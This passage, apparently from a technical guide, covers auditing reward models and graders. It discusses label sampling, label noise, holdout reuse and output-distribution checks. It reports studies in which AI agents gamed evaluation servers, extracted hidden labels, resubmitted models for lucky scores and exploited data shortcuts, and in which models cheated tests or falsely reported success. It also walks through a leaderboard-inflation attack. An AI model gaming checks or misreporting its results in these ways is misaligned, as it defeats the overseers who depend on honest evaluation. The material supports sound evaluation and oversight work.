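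More damaging errors also justify more labels. Zhang and colleagues put one type of fault at a time back into their repaired websites and retrained the agent. Content faults, such as a placeholder where a price should be, were the most common in the raw sites, but many did little harm. Missing submit buttons and unreachable forms were rarer but caused the largest drops in the agent's success, because they made tasks impossible. A random sample of faults would have consisted mostly of the less harmful kind.

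Suppose questions about drug doses make up 2% of the reward model's source and the team considers an error on them 20 times as serious as any other. A random sample of 1,000 pairs contains about 20 on drug doses. Even if the component gets them all right, its error rate on these questions could be as high as 14%. If the team instead allocates labels in proportion to each group's share times the seriousness of its errors, drug doses get about 290 pairs, and a result with no errors lowers that upper limit to 1%. The team still has to weight each group by its true share when it reports overall accuracy.

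The hardest requirement is to sample the outputs that the policy will produce. Zouak and colleagues could audit outputs from trained models because they did the audit after training. Before training, a team can get closer by generating many answers to each question with the starting policy and labelling the ones that the component scores highest. Suppose 1% of answers exploit some flaw and therefore get the top score. They would make up only about 1% of a random sample, but if the team picks the highest-scoring of 64 answers to each question, it will pick one of them for 47% of the questions. The selected answers resemble what training will reward, but the starting policy may never write the answers that a later one discovers.

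### Stretching human labels with a model's

A language model can label 20,000 pairs in the time it takes people to label a few dozen. Its labels alone give a precise estimate of how often the component agrees with the model, which is the wrong quantity to measure. Zhang and colleagues measured the errors of AI checkers by labelling 1,286 website faults by hand. Their best checking system found 87% of these faults, and about 8% of the faults it reported were not real.

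Prediction-powered inference combines the two kinds of label. The model labels a large random sample, people label a small one from the same source, and the model also labels the small one so that the team can measure how far it is off:

estimate = model's figure on the large sample + (people's figure − model's figure) on the small sample

Suppose human labels agree with the reward model on 870 of 1,000 pairs, while the labelling model's labels agree with it on 905 of the same pairs and on 90.0% of 20,000 others. On the shared pairs, the labelling model's labels overstate the reward model's accuracy by 3.5 percentage points, so the corrected estimate of its accuracy is 86.5%.

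The gain in precision depends on how often the model and the people disagree about individual pairs. If they disagree on 75 of the 1,000, the margin shrinks from ±2.1 points to ±1.7, about what the team would get from 1,450 human labels. If they disagree on only 20 and the differences average to zero, the margin is about ±1 point, about what 4,600 human labels would give. If the model disagrees with people often enough, this simple form of the estimate can be less precise than one based on the human labels alone.

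The correction removes the model's average error relative to people, even if the model shares blind spots with the designer, but it does not remove the people's own errors. It also fails if the two samples come from different sources, for instance if people labelled last month's answers and the model labels this month's. An accurate average can also hide errors that cancel, for example if the model scores medical answers too high and legal answers too low.

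### When the labels are wrong

Every figure so far measures agreement with labels. Suppose a tenth of the labels are wrong, at random and independently of the component's mistakes. A component with true accuracy a then agrees with the labels at a rate of

0.9 × a + 0.1 × (1 − a)

Random label errors make a good component look worse than it is. If 10% of the labels are wrong, a perfect component scores 90%, so a pass mark of 95% would reject any component that didn't exceed it by luck. A measured score of 87% corresponds to a true accuracy of about 96%.

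Repeated labelling shows roughly how large this effect is. Two people who each err independently on 10% of pairs disagree on 18% of them. A majority vote among three such people lowers the error rate to 2.8%. But people also disagree because neither answer is better. If 70% of all possible labellers would prefer answer A, a panel of three picks A only 78% of the time, and no component can agree with the panel more often than that on such pairs.

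Audit sets can avoid forced choices of this kind. *RewardBench 2* notes that preference labels are subjective and mostly uses questions whose answers are right or wrong. It also includes questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". On these, a reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one, and gains credit if that gap is larger than the spread among the correct answers. For factual accuracy, the researchers kept a label only when two language models, judging separately, agreed on it. This filter makes the labels cleaner but removes disputed answers, so a score on the remaining answers is weak evidence of how well a reward model judges disputed ones.

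Labelling mistakes that the reward model shares raise its measured accuracy, whereas random ones lower it. Suppose that on 50 of the team's 1,000 pairs, all three labellers prefer a confident but wrong answer, and the reward model has learned the same preference from its training data. The audit counts the model's choices on these pairs as correct. If the other labels are right, the component's true accuracy is 82%, below the pass mark, rather than the 87% it scored. The labellers' perfect agreement on those 50 pairs makes the result look more reliable, and a larger sample only narrows the interval around the wrong figure. To find such errors, the team needs a different kind of evidence, such as labels from a specialist who relabels a random part of the audit set using reference books.

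### Errors that reviewers are least likely to catch

Shared mistakes could become more common when AI systems learn from human approval. *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, May 2026) makes this argument about AI agents that do alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend. The researchers, at the UK's AI Security Institute, focus on what they call hard-to-supervise fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They set aside agents that sabotage the work on purpose.

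Training on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to reviewers, which improves the work when reviewers can recognise good work. On hard-to-supervise tasks, it removes only the errors that people notice, so later human reviewers have to find the kinds of errors that people have already missed. Bowkis and colleagues add that agents make some mistakes no person would make. For example, an agent might name a test file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal the test to the model being tested. Reviewers used to human errors may not think to look for such mistakes.

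Training a designer on reviewers' feedback can lower the share of its errors that reviewers catch, even as its work improves. Suppose its work contains 80 obvious errors, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 20 subtle ones, of which they catch 10%. Reviewers catch 74 of the 100. If training on their feedback removes errors in the same proportions, 8 obvious and 18 subtle errors remain, and reviewers catch only 9 of these 26. They now miss 17 errors instead of 26, so the work has improved, but anyone who still assumes that review catches three quarters of errors will badly underestimate how many remain. The number of missed errors would rise only if training also taught the designer new ways to make wrong work look right.

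Bowkis and colleagues cite evidence that current models behave badly on hard tasks. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These figures support the claim that models will fake success under pressure, but they include only faults that people caught, so they do not show how many errors escape review.

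A defender of audits can reply that people can judge many components' decisions well. Bowkis and colleagues distinguish fuzzy tasks from crisp ones, on which experts reliably agree, and they accept that people can judge some fuzzy tasks easily, such as whether a picture contains a bus. Whether a proposed counterexample works is a crisp question, so their argument is weak against the SYMCE audit but much stronger against a reward model meant to recognise honest answers or sound research plans.

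Blinding also helps, because a labeller who compares two answers without seeing the component's scores cannot be persuaded by the designer's explanation of them. The audit then measures agreement with an independent judgement, which is harder to exploit than a reviewer's approval of a finished design. This protection is incomplete, because the answers may come from a policy trained to please people, and the component may have learned from labels that share the audit labellers' biases.

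The team can also make the audit labels better than the ones the designer learned from by using specialists, more time and reference material. Bowkis and colleagues discuss careful selection of judges, better interfaces and structured deliberation, but expect these to fall short because human judgement has limits. Another approach is to break a hard judgement into easier ones, such as checking each citation before judging the whole answer. They think this is useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole, but how often that is true of alignment research is, in their view, an open question.

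Their case also relies on the lack of safe feedback in alignment, where the first sign of an error might be the release of a dangerous model. Most faults in components are less serious. If a reward model teaches a policy to sound certain when it is guessing, the team may notice, restore the baseline and retrain. But the team can't catch a fault this way when the component is meant to instil a property that nobody can observe before release.

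The most direct response is to measure what reviewers miss. Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying tasks that experts can judge and non-experts cannot, and finished research whose results the AI has not seen. They also propose having one team hide errors in research papers for another to find. An audit team can test its labellers the same way. If it adds 100 pairs in which a specialist has confirmed that the more persuasive answer is wrong, and the labellers choose correctly in 80, they miss about a fifth of errors of that type. Errors that remain in the work of an AI designer trained on human approval are probably harder to spot than those a specialist thought to include, so the real miss rate may well be higher.

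## Repeated testing and what the designer learns from the scores

The lower bound of 85.3% for the reward model that got 870 of 1,000 pairs right is valid only if the designer finished the component before anything about the audit labels could influence it. In that case, the measured accuracy differs from the true accuracy only by chance. If the labels influenced which component the team ended up testing, part of the 87% may come from a fit to these particular pairs that would not carry over to new pairs from the same source.

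Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, explain that an estimate from a holdout set (data kept back from training, such as an audit set) is valid because the predictor is independent of that set. They add that people rarely use a holdout set only once. A designer whose first reward model fails will try again, and the team will want to reuse the same pairs because it has already paid for 500 hours of labelling.

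### The best of 150 candidates

Suppose the designer delivers 150 reward models together, and each has a true agreement rate with the labels of 84%, below the required 85%. The team scores them all on the same 1,000 pairs and keeps the one with the highest score. Each score has a standard error of 1.16 percentage points. The highest of 150 independent draws from a normal distribution is on average about 2.65 standard errors above the mean, so the winner scores about 87%, three points above its true rate. A single model of this quality would reach the strict pass mark of 870 about once in 200 tests. The best of 150 reaches it about half the time, but still agrees with the labels on only about 84% of new pairs.

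The effect grows slowly with the number of candidates, from 1.8 points for the best of ten to 3.8 for the best of 1,000. It is smaller when the candidates make similar mistakes, because an audit set that happens to be easy then raises all their scores by similar amounts. If the correlation between the candidates' results is 0.5, the best of 150 scores about 2.2 points too high.

A team that knows how many candidates it will test can correct for this by dividing the 5% risk equally among the 150 tests. This raises the pass mark from 870 to about 890.

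### When each score guides the next design

That correction works because the designer built all 150 candidates before it saw a score. A designer that sees each score before building the next candidate can inflate its scores much more. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows this with an attack on the leaderboards of machine learning competitions. In a version adapted to the reward model, the designer submits many components that choose between answers by an arbitrary rule unrelated to quality, so each is right on about half of all pairs. It keeps those that score above 50% and combines them into one component that follows their majority vote. Each one it keeps agrees with the audit labels slightly more often than chance, and the vote adds up these small advantages.

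| Worthless components submitted | Score of the best one on 1,000 pairs | Score of the majority vote | True accuracy of either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 52% | 50% |
| 150 | 54% | 59% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

The designer can use the scores alone to raise its result without improving the component, even if it never sees a pair or a label. With k submissions and n labels, this false gain grows roughly as √(k/n). Rounding the scores does not help much, because the attack works as long as each reported score is accurate to within 1/√n, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 pairs.

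Ordinary data analysis can produce the same result without any attack. Dwork and colleagues simulated an analyst with 10,000 training examples, 10,000 holdout examples and 10,000 attributes, none of which had any connection to the labels. The analyst kept the attributes whose correlation with the label was large enough and had the same sign in both sets, then built a classifier from the 500 strongest. The classifier scored over 63% on the holdout set, although no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. An AI agent that keeps only the changes that raise its score follows much the same procedure.

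### How much overfitting happens in practice

Real competitions have mostly shown less overfitting than this theory suggests. Blum and Hardt reran a photo-rating contest from the competition site Kaggle, with 1,785 valid submissions from 200 teams, and found little overfitting. The differences between public scores and scores on withheld data were about as large as chance would produce.

In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) suggest that repeated testing may cause little overfitting because successful methods usually consist of a few familiar choices, which leave little room for details of one test set. To test this, they had Claude agents develop models for eight tasks, including training a reward model. Another agent then compressed each winning method into a prompt of 32 or 64 tokens, and a fresh agent rebuilt the model from that prompt and the training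 data. The rebuilt models largely matched the originals.

The agents behaved differently when the researchers gave them the validation data (the examples used to compare models during development) and told them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the result on withheld data, and these false gains disappeared when a fresh agent rebuilt the model from a short prompt. A team could check a suspicious component the same way, by giving a second designer a one-line description of the method and no access to the scores. If the second designer can't reproduce the result, the first probably fitted the audit set.

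Milder pressure also does some harm. In *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposed up to eight changes in each of 200 rounds to a program that classifies types of forest. Under the worst of the usual acceptance rules, 20.7% of the adopted changes did not improve the program on a separate set of 50,000 examples. *AIRA_2* (2026) cites an earlier experiment on *MLE-bench*, which tests agents on past machine learning competitions. Choosing each agent's final entry by its test score instead of its validation score raised the share of medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. That gap somewhat overstates the harm of choosing by validation score, because an entry chosen by its test score also benefits from luck on the test.

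A team can therefore expect an honest designer with a handful of attempts to overfit only a little, but it can't rely on this for an agent that makes hundreds of attempts and is told to raise the score.

### Fresh pairs, and answers of one word

The simplest remedy is to label a new sample for every submission. The designer may then use everything it learned from the old pairs, because none of it concerns the new ones. But labelling ten samples of 1,000 pairs takes 5,000 hours. Ten attempts also still give a poor component ten chances to pass by luck, so the pass mark has to rise too.

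A team can get nearly the same protection from one set of pairs if it tells the designer only "pass" or "fail", fixes the number of attempts in advance and stops at the first pass. Until that pass, the designer knows only that every earlier component failed. Its tenth component is therefore the one it would have built after nine fails whatever the 1,000 pairs contained. All ten components are effectively fixed before testing, so the simple correction applies.

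| Attempts allowed | Pass mark out of 1,000 | Chance that a component with a true figure of 89% passes on one attempt | Pairs needed to reject such a component at most 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 870 | 98% | 760 |
| 10 | 880 | 86% | 1,290 |
| 150 | 890 | 52% | 1,870 |

In every row, the chance that at least one component with a true figure of 85% or lower passes is at most about 5%. Ten attempts instead of one require about 530 extra pairs, which take 265 hours to label.

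The saving holds only if the designer learns nothing beyond pass or fail. An engineer who reads the errors and tells the designer that its model does badly on medical questions has revealed far more than that. The same is true of an error message that quotes a pair, or a log of old scores that the next designer can read.

In experiments by Bertran and colleagues, agents that received only a single bit about each model, whether it beat the best so far, did at least as well as agents that saw full scores. The designer can also measure anything it likes on its own preference data.

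### Rules for longer searches

A team may want the designer to improve on a component that has already passed. The designer's later work then depends on which earlier attempts succeeded, so the team has to allow for every possible sequence of answers. For up to 50 attempts and seven improvements on 5,000 validation examples, Bertran and colleagues calculate a margin of 2.4 points for the first accepted model and 4.7 points for the seventh. With 1,000 examples, the same formula gives 5.3 and 10.5 points, which is too wide for a pass mark that has to separate 84% from 87%. They also give a tighter version for classification that can halve the margin when accuracy is high.

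Sun and colleagues turn the same idea into a rule for accepting changes. Their method compares each candidate with the current component on the same examples. If the designer offers one candidate at a time, the test in round t, after p earlier acceptances, may use this much of the total risk α:

α / [t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p)]

C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways p acceptances could fall among the earlier rounds. The total over all rounds and histories never exceeds α, so with α = 5% there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted change is a real improvement. In the experiments, the share of false acceptances fell to zero, and the final programs were within 0.04 percentage points of the best that other rules produced.

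But later improvements have to be larger to be detected. Suppose that on 15% of the team's 1,000 pairs, either a new reward model or the current one is correct, but not both. Under Sun and colleagues' formula for the smallest detectable gain, the first candidate needs a true lead of about 3.9 points, while the twentieth, after two acceptances, needs about 7.2. The team would need about 3,400 pairs to detect a 3.9-point lead for the twentieth candidate.

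Earlier methods let the designer see some scores. The Ladder, which Blum and Hardt designed for competitions, publishes a new score only if it beats the contestant's previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old one. This keeps contestants from building on small random rises. The Ladder's worst-case error grows with the logarithm of the number of submissions, rather than with the square root as on an ordinary leaderboard. In a simulated attack on 4,000 labels, the ordinary leaderboard's scores became badly inflated, while the Ladder's showed only a small bias.

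The Ladder's formal guarantee is weak for small samples. It limits the error to a multiple of (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), where k is the number of submissions and n is the number of pairs. For 1,000 submissions on 1,000 pairs, this is 24 points before the multiplier. The guarantee also assumes that each contestant has one account. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of labels the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts, so nine agents that pool their results could need about nine times as many.

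Thresholdout, the reusable holdout that Dwork and colleagues proposed, compares a score on data the designer already has with the score on the hidden set. If the two are close, say, within four points, it returns the score on the designer's own data, which the designer could have computed itself. If they are further apart, it returns the hidden score with random noise added and deducts one from a budget of such answers. It stops answering when the budget runs out. In the simulation with worthless attributes, Thresholdout prevented the false score of 63%.

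The method suits exploration better than acceptance, since an answer that may be four points out cannot settle whether a component has reached 85%. It also needs public and hidden data from similar sources. If the designer's preference data are easier than the audit pairs, the public and hidden scores will differ every time and soon use up the budget. For 100 questions, a budget of ten and a tolerance of four points, the formula in the proof requires more than 80 million examples. The researchers used looser settings in their experiment and write that the values in the proof are not meant for direct use.

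All these rules protect a team from luck in the choice of pairs, but not from a flaw that affects the whole source. If longer answers usually win in the source, a reward model that measures length will score well on the audit set and on any fresh sample from the same source.

### Nine agents with unlimited scoring

*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an April 2026 Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, ran into both problems. The researchers asked AI agents to work on the open question of how to train a strong model when the only labels come from a weaker one. The weak model stands for human supervisors, and the strong one for a future system more capable than they are. The teacher was a chat model with 0.5 billion parameters, and the student was a base model with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chat answers people preferred, as a reward model does.

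They measured success as the performance gap recovered:

(student trained on weak labels − weak teacher) / (student trained on true labels − weak teacher)

A value of 0 means the student did no better than its teacher, and 1 means it did as well as if it had learned from correct labels. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, or 800 agent-hours, and shared their findings and code. Their best method reached 0.97. The work cost about $18,000.

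The researchers removed all the true labels from the agents' workspaces. To test an idea, an agent sent its predictions to a separate server, which returned the recovered gap, with no limit on submissions. The researchers acknowledge that this effectively turned their test set into a validation set. The score of 0.97 is therefore the best of a long series that the agents had used to choose their next steps, and is probably somewhat too high.

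Some agents also exploited the scoring by picking out lucky runs and by using the server's answers to learn about hidden labels. Others found shortcuts in the data that predicted the right label without the weak teacher. The researchers had not foreseen these tricks, and the agents found new ones after each repair. Anthropic's announcement of the study, *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), adds that the team detected and disqualified such entries.

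Wen and colleagues report that capping the number of submissions suppressed the tricks only when the cap was as low as about ten over hundreds of hours of work. Under any cap they considered practical, the agents used their submissions more carefully but kept using the same tricks. The server still answered each submission with a full numerical score, so the study does not show whether pass-or-fail answers would have worked better against attempts to extract labels. Pass-or-fail answers would not have stopped the shortcuts, because those do raise the score on any data that contain the same pattern.

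The researchers had tried to guard against shortcuts by using test data that was harder or came from other sources. For the mathematics task, for example, the agents trained on one collection of problems, and the test included problems from a competition. Some shortcuts worked on both, such as choosing the most common answer to a problem, which was usually correct. This kind of split exposes a shortcut only if the shortcut fails on the new data, and people can't choose data to expose a shortcut they haven't thought of.

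A harder test is to move a finished method to a different task. The researchers took two methods that agents had developed on chat preferences and applied them to judging mathematical answers and computer code. They let themselves adjust settings but not change the methods.

| Where the researchers tried the method | Best method | Second method |
|---|---|---|
| Judging mathematical answers | 0.94 | 0.75 |
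| Judging computer code | 0.47 | Worse than the weak teacher |

The best method still scored 0.47 on code, about twice what the human-tuned methods achieved. Luck on the chat data could not have produced these results, so the agents had found something real, although how much it helped varied greatly between tasks. The second method relied on the strong model's untrained guesses, which are much poorer for code than for mathematics.

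The last trial used Anthropic's production training system and Claude Sonnet 4, and the gain of 0.5 points was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested as the agents' most effective, but Wen and colleagues identify it as one that had recovered 0.78 of the gap on the chat data. The method that recovered 0.97 of the gap may therefore never have had a production trial. Wen and colleagues tried only one simple way of reading the model's preferences and suspect that a better one would help. They recommend that others let agents work on several datasets and then test the results on entirely new ones.

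### Separate benchmarks for optimising, selecting and testing

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, a follow-up from August 2026, adopted much of this advice. Chen, Wen and Kirchner asked agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small language models, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each behaviour for up to 48 hours. Each method had about 30 minutes on one graphics processor to train the model.

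The researchers gave different data to each stage of the work:

- **Optimising.** The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks per failure. The overall score was a geometric mean of the improvements, so a method that failed to improve any one benchmark scored zero.
- **Selecting.** The researchers chose among the leading methods with another benchmark, which the agents never saw.
- **Testing.** The chosen method then went through Petri, a tool in which a language model invents scenarios to provoke the bad behaviour and a judge rates the response. The researchers used these ratings to choose nothing.

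The agents submitted trained models, not predictions, and never saw a test example. The held-out data belonged to a separate user account, and the operating system blocked the agents from reading it. The evaluator returned only overall figures.

For all ten failures, the method with the highest optimising score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Under Petri, the selected methods beat the untrained model in almost every comparison. The methods also produced gains in models up to 4.7 times as large.

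An additional experiment showed the importance of using several benchmarks. One team of agents tried to stop a model from following instructions hidden in its data, and saw its score on only one benchmark. Its best method closed 70.9% of the gap to a perfect score on that benchmark. On two benchmarks for the same failure that the agents had not seen, the method closed 2.0% of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. The operating system had kept the test examples secret throughout, but the agents still fitted their method to the style of one test.

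Higher optimising scores also stopped predicting better behaviour at some point. For deception, the researchers used Petri, where lower ratings are safer, to test four methods from across the ranking. The method near the bottom got 8.1, one near the middle 5.4 and the winner 5.7. The difference between the last two was within the margin of error. Chen and colleagues warn that four methods for each of two failures are too few to show whether the gains level off. A team that sees this pattern in a component search has a reason to stop early, since each further round makes the audit set less useful and brings little improvement.

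The design has weaknesses as a human-held check. People controlled the final test, but a Claude model invented the scenarios and judged the answers, and the agents were Claude models too, so they may share blind spots. The test for lost ability was lenient. It rejected a method only if the trained model was clearly worse than the original, which required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points with 200 or 300 questions per benchmark. All ten selected methods passed, even though each lowered the score for following instructions, five of them by 9.5 to 12 points.

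The researchers also monitored the agents for cheating, which they confirmed in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In 26 of these, an agent resubmitted the same model to try for a better score by chance. One of these reruns reached the top three on its leaderboard, but none became a reported method.

### The comparison with 28 researchers

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods for the same benchmarks. The participants submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the ten failures, and spent up to eight hours on each idea. For all seven failures, the agents' best method scored higher than the best human idea, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. Giving agents a human idea to start from made no clear difference in a comparison of 30 runs with one and 30 without.

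The paper admits that the contest was uneven, since each person submitted an idea once and never saw a score, while the agents could revise their methods after every result. The agents' figure was also the highest of about 150 scored methods, which biases it upwards, as with the 150 reward models. A typical benchmark in the study had about 200 test examples. If a model gets half of them right, the standard error is 3.5 points, and the best of 150 equally good methods would score about nine points too high on that benchmark alone. Averaging over several benchmarks reduces this bias. The people had only about four ideas per failure, so their best score gained much less from luck.

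Selection alone can't explain the agents' results, because their methods also did well on the held-out benchmark and under Petri. But the size of their lead over the human ideas is uncertain. The researchers could measure it without selection bias by scoring the agents' top-scoring method and the best human idea once more on new examples.

The team with the reward model can plan for such a final test from the start. If it labels 2,000 pairs, it can use 1,000 to give the designer detailed scores throughout the search and keep the other 1,000 sealed until the designer delivers its final component. The single-attempt pass mark of 870 then applies however many versions came before. To allow a second attempt on the sealed pairs if the component fails, the team must decide to do so before the first attempt, set a higher mark for both attempts in advance, and tell the designer only that the first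 one failed.

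## Constraints on the distribution of outputs

The team needs 1,000 hours to label 2,000 pairs, but the reward model can score 100,000 unlabelled answers in just over eight hours. People can detect some faults from those scores alone. For example, a grader must be broken if it passes 99% of the answers from a policy that can barely do the task.

### Checks that need few or no labels

| Check | What the team measures | A fault it can expose |
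|---|---|---|
| Range | The lowest and highest scores | Overflow, or the wrong scale |
| Approval rate | The share of outputs a grader passes | A grader that passes almost anything |
| Shape of the histogram | The share of scores in each of, say, 20 bins | Most scores piled up at one value |
| Length | How often the longer of two answers scores higher | Reward for padding |
| Groups | Average scores for answers in different dialects | Lower scores for one dialect |
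| Swapping | The share of pairs where the verdict fails to reverse | A preference for whichever answer comes first |
| Rewording | The share of pairs where a paraphrase changes the verdict | Reliance on particular words |

The team can often derive a pass mark for these checks from the accuracy it wants. Suppose people have labelled enough of the starting policy's answers to know that 30% are right. If a grader passes 55 of every 100 answers, at least 25 of those 55 are wrong, because only 30 of the 100 are right. This means at least 45% of the grader's approvals are wrong.

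A similar calculation works for length. Longer answers may be better, so a correlation between score and length isn't enough to show a fault. But if the labellers preferred the longer answer in 58% of the audit pairs and the reward model scores it higher in 75%, its ranking differs from theirs on at least 17% of the pairs. Its measured accuracy is therefore at most 83%, which is below the pass mark.

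Swapping and rewording give an upper limit on accuracy without any labels. If a change doesn't alter people's preference but reverses the component's verdict, one of the two verdicts is wrong. A component that reverses on a share f of pairs therefore has an average accuracy of at most 1 − f/2 across the original and changed pairs. For example, a reversal rate above 30% means the average accuracy is below 85%.

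A grader can pass two groups at equal rates and still treat them unequally. For example, it might pass 60% of essays in each of two dialects while judging one dialect well and guessing on the other. If 60% of the essays in both dialects are good, 40% of its approvals in the second dialect are wrong. Unequal rates may be correct if the essays differ in quality. A cleaner check is to change only a sign of group membership, such as a name, and require the score to stay nearly the same.

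### A reversed reward model passes

Suppose the designer makes a sign error and delivers −r instead of r. If the scores are symmetric around zero, the histogram doesn't change. Even if they aren't, someone could reverse the ranking without changing the histogram by giving the lowest score to the answer that had the highest, the second lowest to the answer that had the second highest, and so on. In either case, a model that was right on 87% of pairs is now right on 13%.

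The reversed model has the same range as the original, responds correctly to swapping, and switches its preferred answer under rewording on the same pairs. The length check might catch the reversal, but only if the original scores were related to length. A histogram shows how many answers received each score but not which answers, so any reshuffling of scores among answers passes.

A few labels are usually enough to show whether a component tends to order pairs correctly or backwards. A component that is right on 13% of pairs would get a majority of 11 pairs right only about once in 800 tests. The team can also build pairs whose correct order it already knows, for example by pairing an answer to a question with a reply to a different question. These pairs need no labelling, but they are easy, and a component that gets them right may still fail on hard ones.

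### Deciding whether two samples differ

A *two-sample test* uses a sample from each of two sources to decide whether the sources could be the same. A team might use one to check that a data generator covers 1,000 topics in the same proportions as users' questions. A common measure of the distance between two sets of proportions, p and q, is the sum of |p_i − q_i| over all topics, which is 0 if the sources are identical and 2 if they have no topics in common.

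Chan, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal Algorithms for Testing Closeness of Discrete Distributions*, count the items X_i and Y_i that fall in each category and compute

Z = sum of [(X_i − Y_i)² − X_i − Y_i] / (X_i + Y_i)

When the sources are the same, chance alone makes (X_i − Y_i)² about as large as X_i + Y_i on average, so Z stays near zero. A real difference raises Z. With n categories, telling identical sources from sources at least ε apart requires a number of samples that grows as the larger of n^(2/3)/ε^(4/3) and n^(1/2)/ε². Provably, no test can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

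| Categories | Samples for ε = 0.2 | Samples for ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 110 | 450 |
| 1,000 | 850 | 3,200 |
| 1,000,000 | 85,000 | 215,000 |

These figures omit the constant factor and assume a test that is right two times in three. Lowering the chance of error to 1% by repeating the test and taking the majority verdict would take more than 40 repetitions. A better design needs at most about four times the samples of a single test, according to the formula in *Optimal Testing of Discrete Distributions with High Probability* (2020).

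A team replacing a component rarely wants identical outputs, since the new one is supposed to be better. It wants to allow small differences and reject large ones, which takes more samples. Chan and colleagues cite a result that, for n categories and a fixed precision, the number of samples needed grows as n/log n instead of n^(2/3). With a million categories, that is about 72,000 samples instead of 10,000, ignoring constant factors.

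Whole answers have far too many possible values to serve as categories, so the team has to choose which features to compare. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measure how alike two texts are by counting the positions where they have the same token. They then compute

(average similarity within sample 1) + (average similarity within sample 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the samples)

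and reject when the result is larger than chance would produce. With 25 prompts and ten texts per prompt, the test detected models that someone had compressed or watermarked in a median of 77.4% of trials. Applied to commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, it flagged 11 of 31 as different from the weights Meta had released. A team that runs its component through such a service could use the test to check that it is still running the one it accepted.

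What the test can miss depends on which features it compares. The token comparison had much less power to detect a switch from 32-bit to 16-bit arithmetic. A test that compared only whether answers were correct would miss every change that left accuracy the same.

Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto (2026), in *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers*, make this limit explicit by fixing a class of yes-or-no questions in advance and measuring the largest difference between the two sources on any one question. Testing whether strings of n bits are uniformly random takes about 2^(n/2) samples in general. Testing against a class of questions whose variety, by a standard measure, is d takes only about d/ε² samples for an accuracy of ε. For example, a team can use about 2,100 outputs to estimate the answers to 1,000 questions ("Does it contain a list?", "Does it refuse?"), with 95% confidence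 that every estimate is within five percentage points. For very rich classes, a team may have enough samples but still need too much computation to find the question that reveals a difference.

### Accurate but slow to train on

The audit in the earlier sections measured accuracy, which depends only on the order of the scores. Training also depends on the gaps between them, because the further an answer's score is from the policy's average, the more training raises or lowers that answer's probability. If a reward model gives nearly the same score to every answer the policy is likely to write, the training signal is weak.

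Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, measure this with *reward variance*. For one prompt x it is

average over the policy's answers y of (r(x, y) − r̄(x))²

where r̄(x) is the average score of those answers. It equals half the average squared gap between the scores of two answers drawn independently. They prove that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount is at least a constant times

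(average reward variance over the training prompts)^(−1/3)

The constant depends on the size of the gain, the penalty for drift, the maximum answer length and the network. A thousandfold drop in variance raises this minimum tenfold. The bound applies to the true reward as well as the score used in training.

A perfectly accurate reward model can therefore train a policy arbitrarily slowly, because it can put every pair of answers in the right order but have large score gaps only for answers that the policy almost never writes. An almost completely inaccurate model can train the policy quickly by giving one good answer a much higher score than all others. Another theorem shows that which of two reward models is better can depend on the starting policy. The proofs of fast training assume exact gradients and a simplified policy with a separate adjustable number for every possible answer, while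 the lower bound holds for ordinary language models.

In the main experiment, the researchers trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model and used a strong existing reward model as the "true" reward. They trained five other reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public collection. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but narrowed the gaps between scores. The table shows five of the seven rewards on a common scale.

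| Reward used in training | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned from the policy's answers only | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Learned from half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Learned from the public collection only | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward with squeezed gaps | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

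The squeezed version raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models. In the first couple of passes through the data, training on a learned reward model raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward itself. With longer training, the gains from learned models levelled off sooner and could reverse. After one pass, the correlation with the gain in true reward was 0.83 for variance, −0.51 for accuracy on the public collection, and 0.94 for the average of variance and accuracy on both kinds of answers. These correlations are rough because there were so few reward models.

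In a second experiment, Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, and the best reward model differed from policy to policy. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own score, but it was inaccurate, and the true reward did not rise to match. Random noise can easily produce high variance, so a variance check can only supplement an accuracy test.

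The team can add this clause to its interface: on 500 training prompts, with eight answers to each from the starting policy, the average reward variance must be at least 80% of the baseline's. Nobody has to label the 4,000 answers. The 80% is a judgement. Three details matter:

- The team has to put both components on the same scale, because doubling every score quadruples the variance. It can divide each component's scores by their standard deviation on a fixed pool of reference answers, and should use the same scaling in training.
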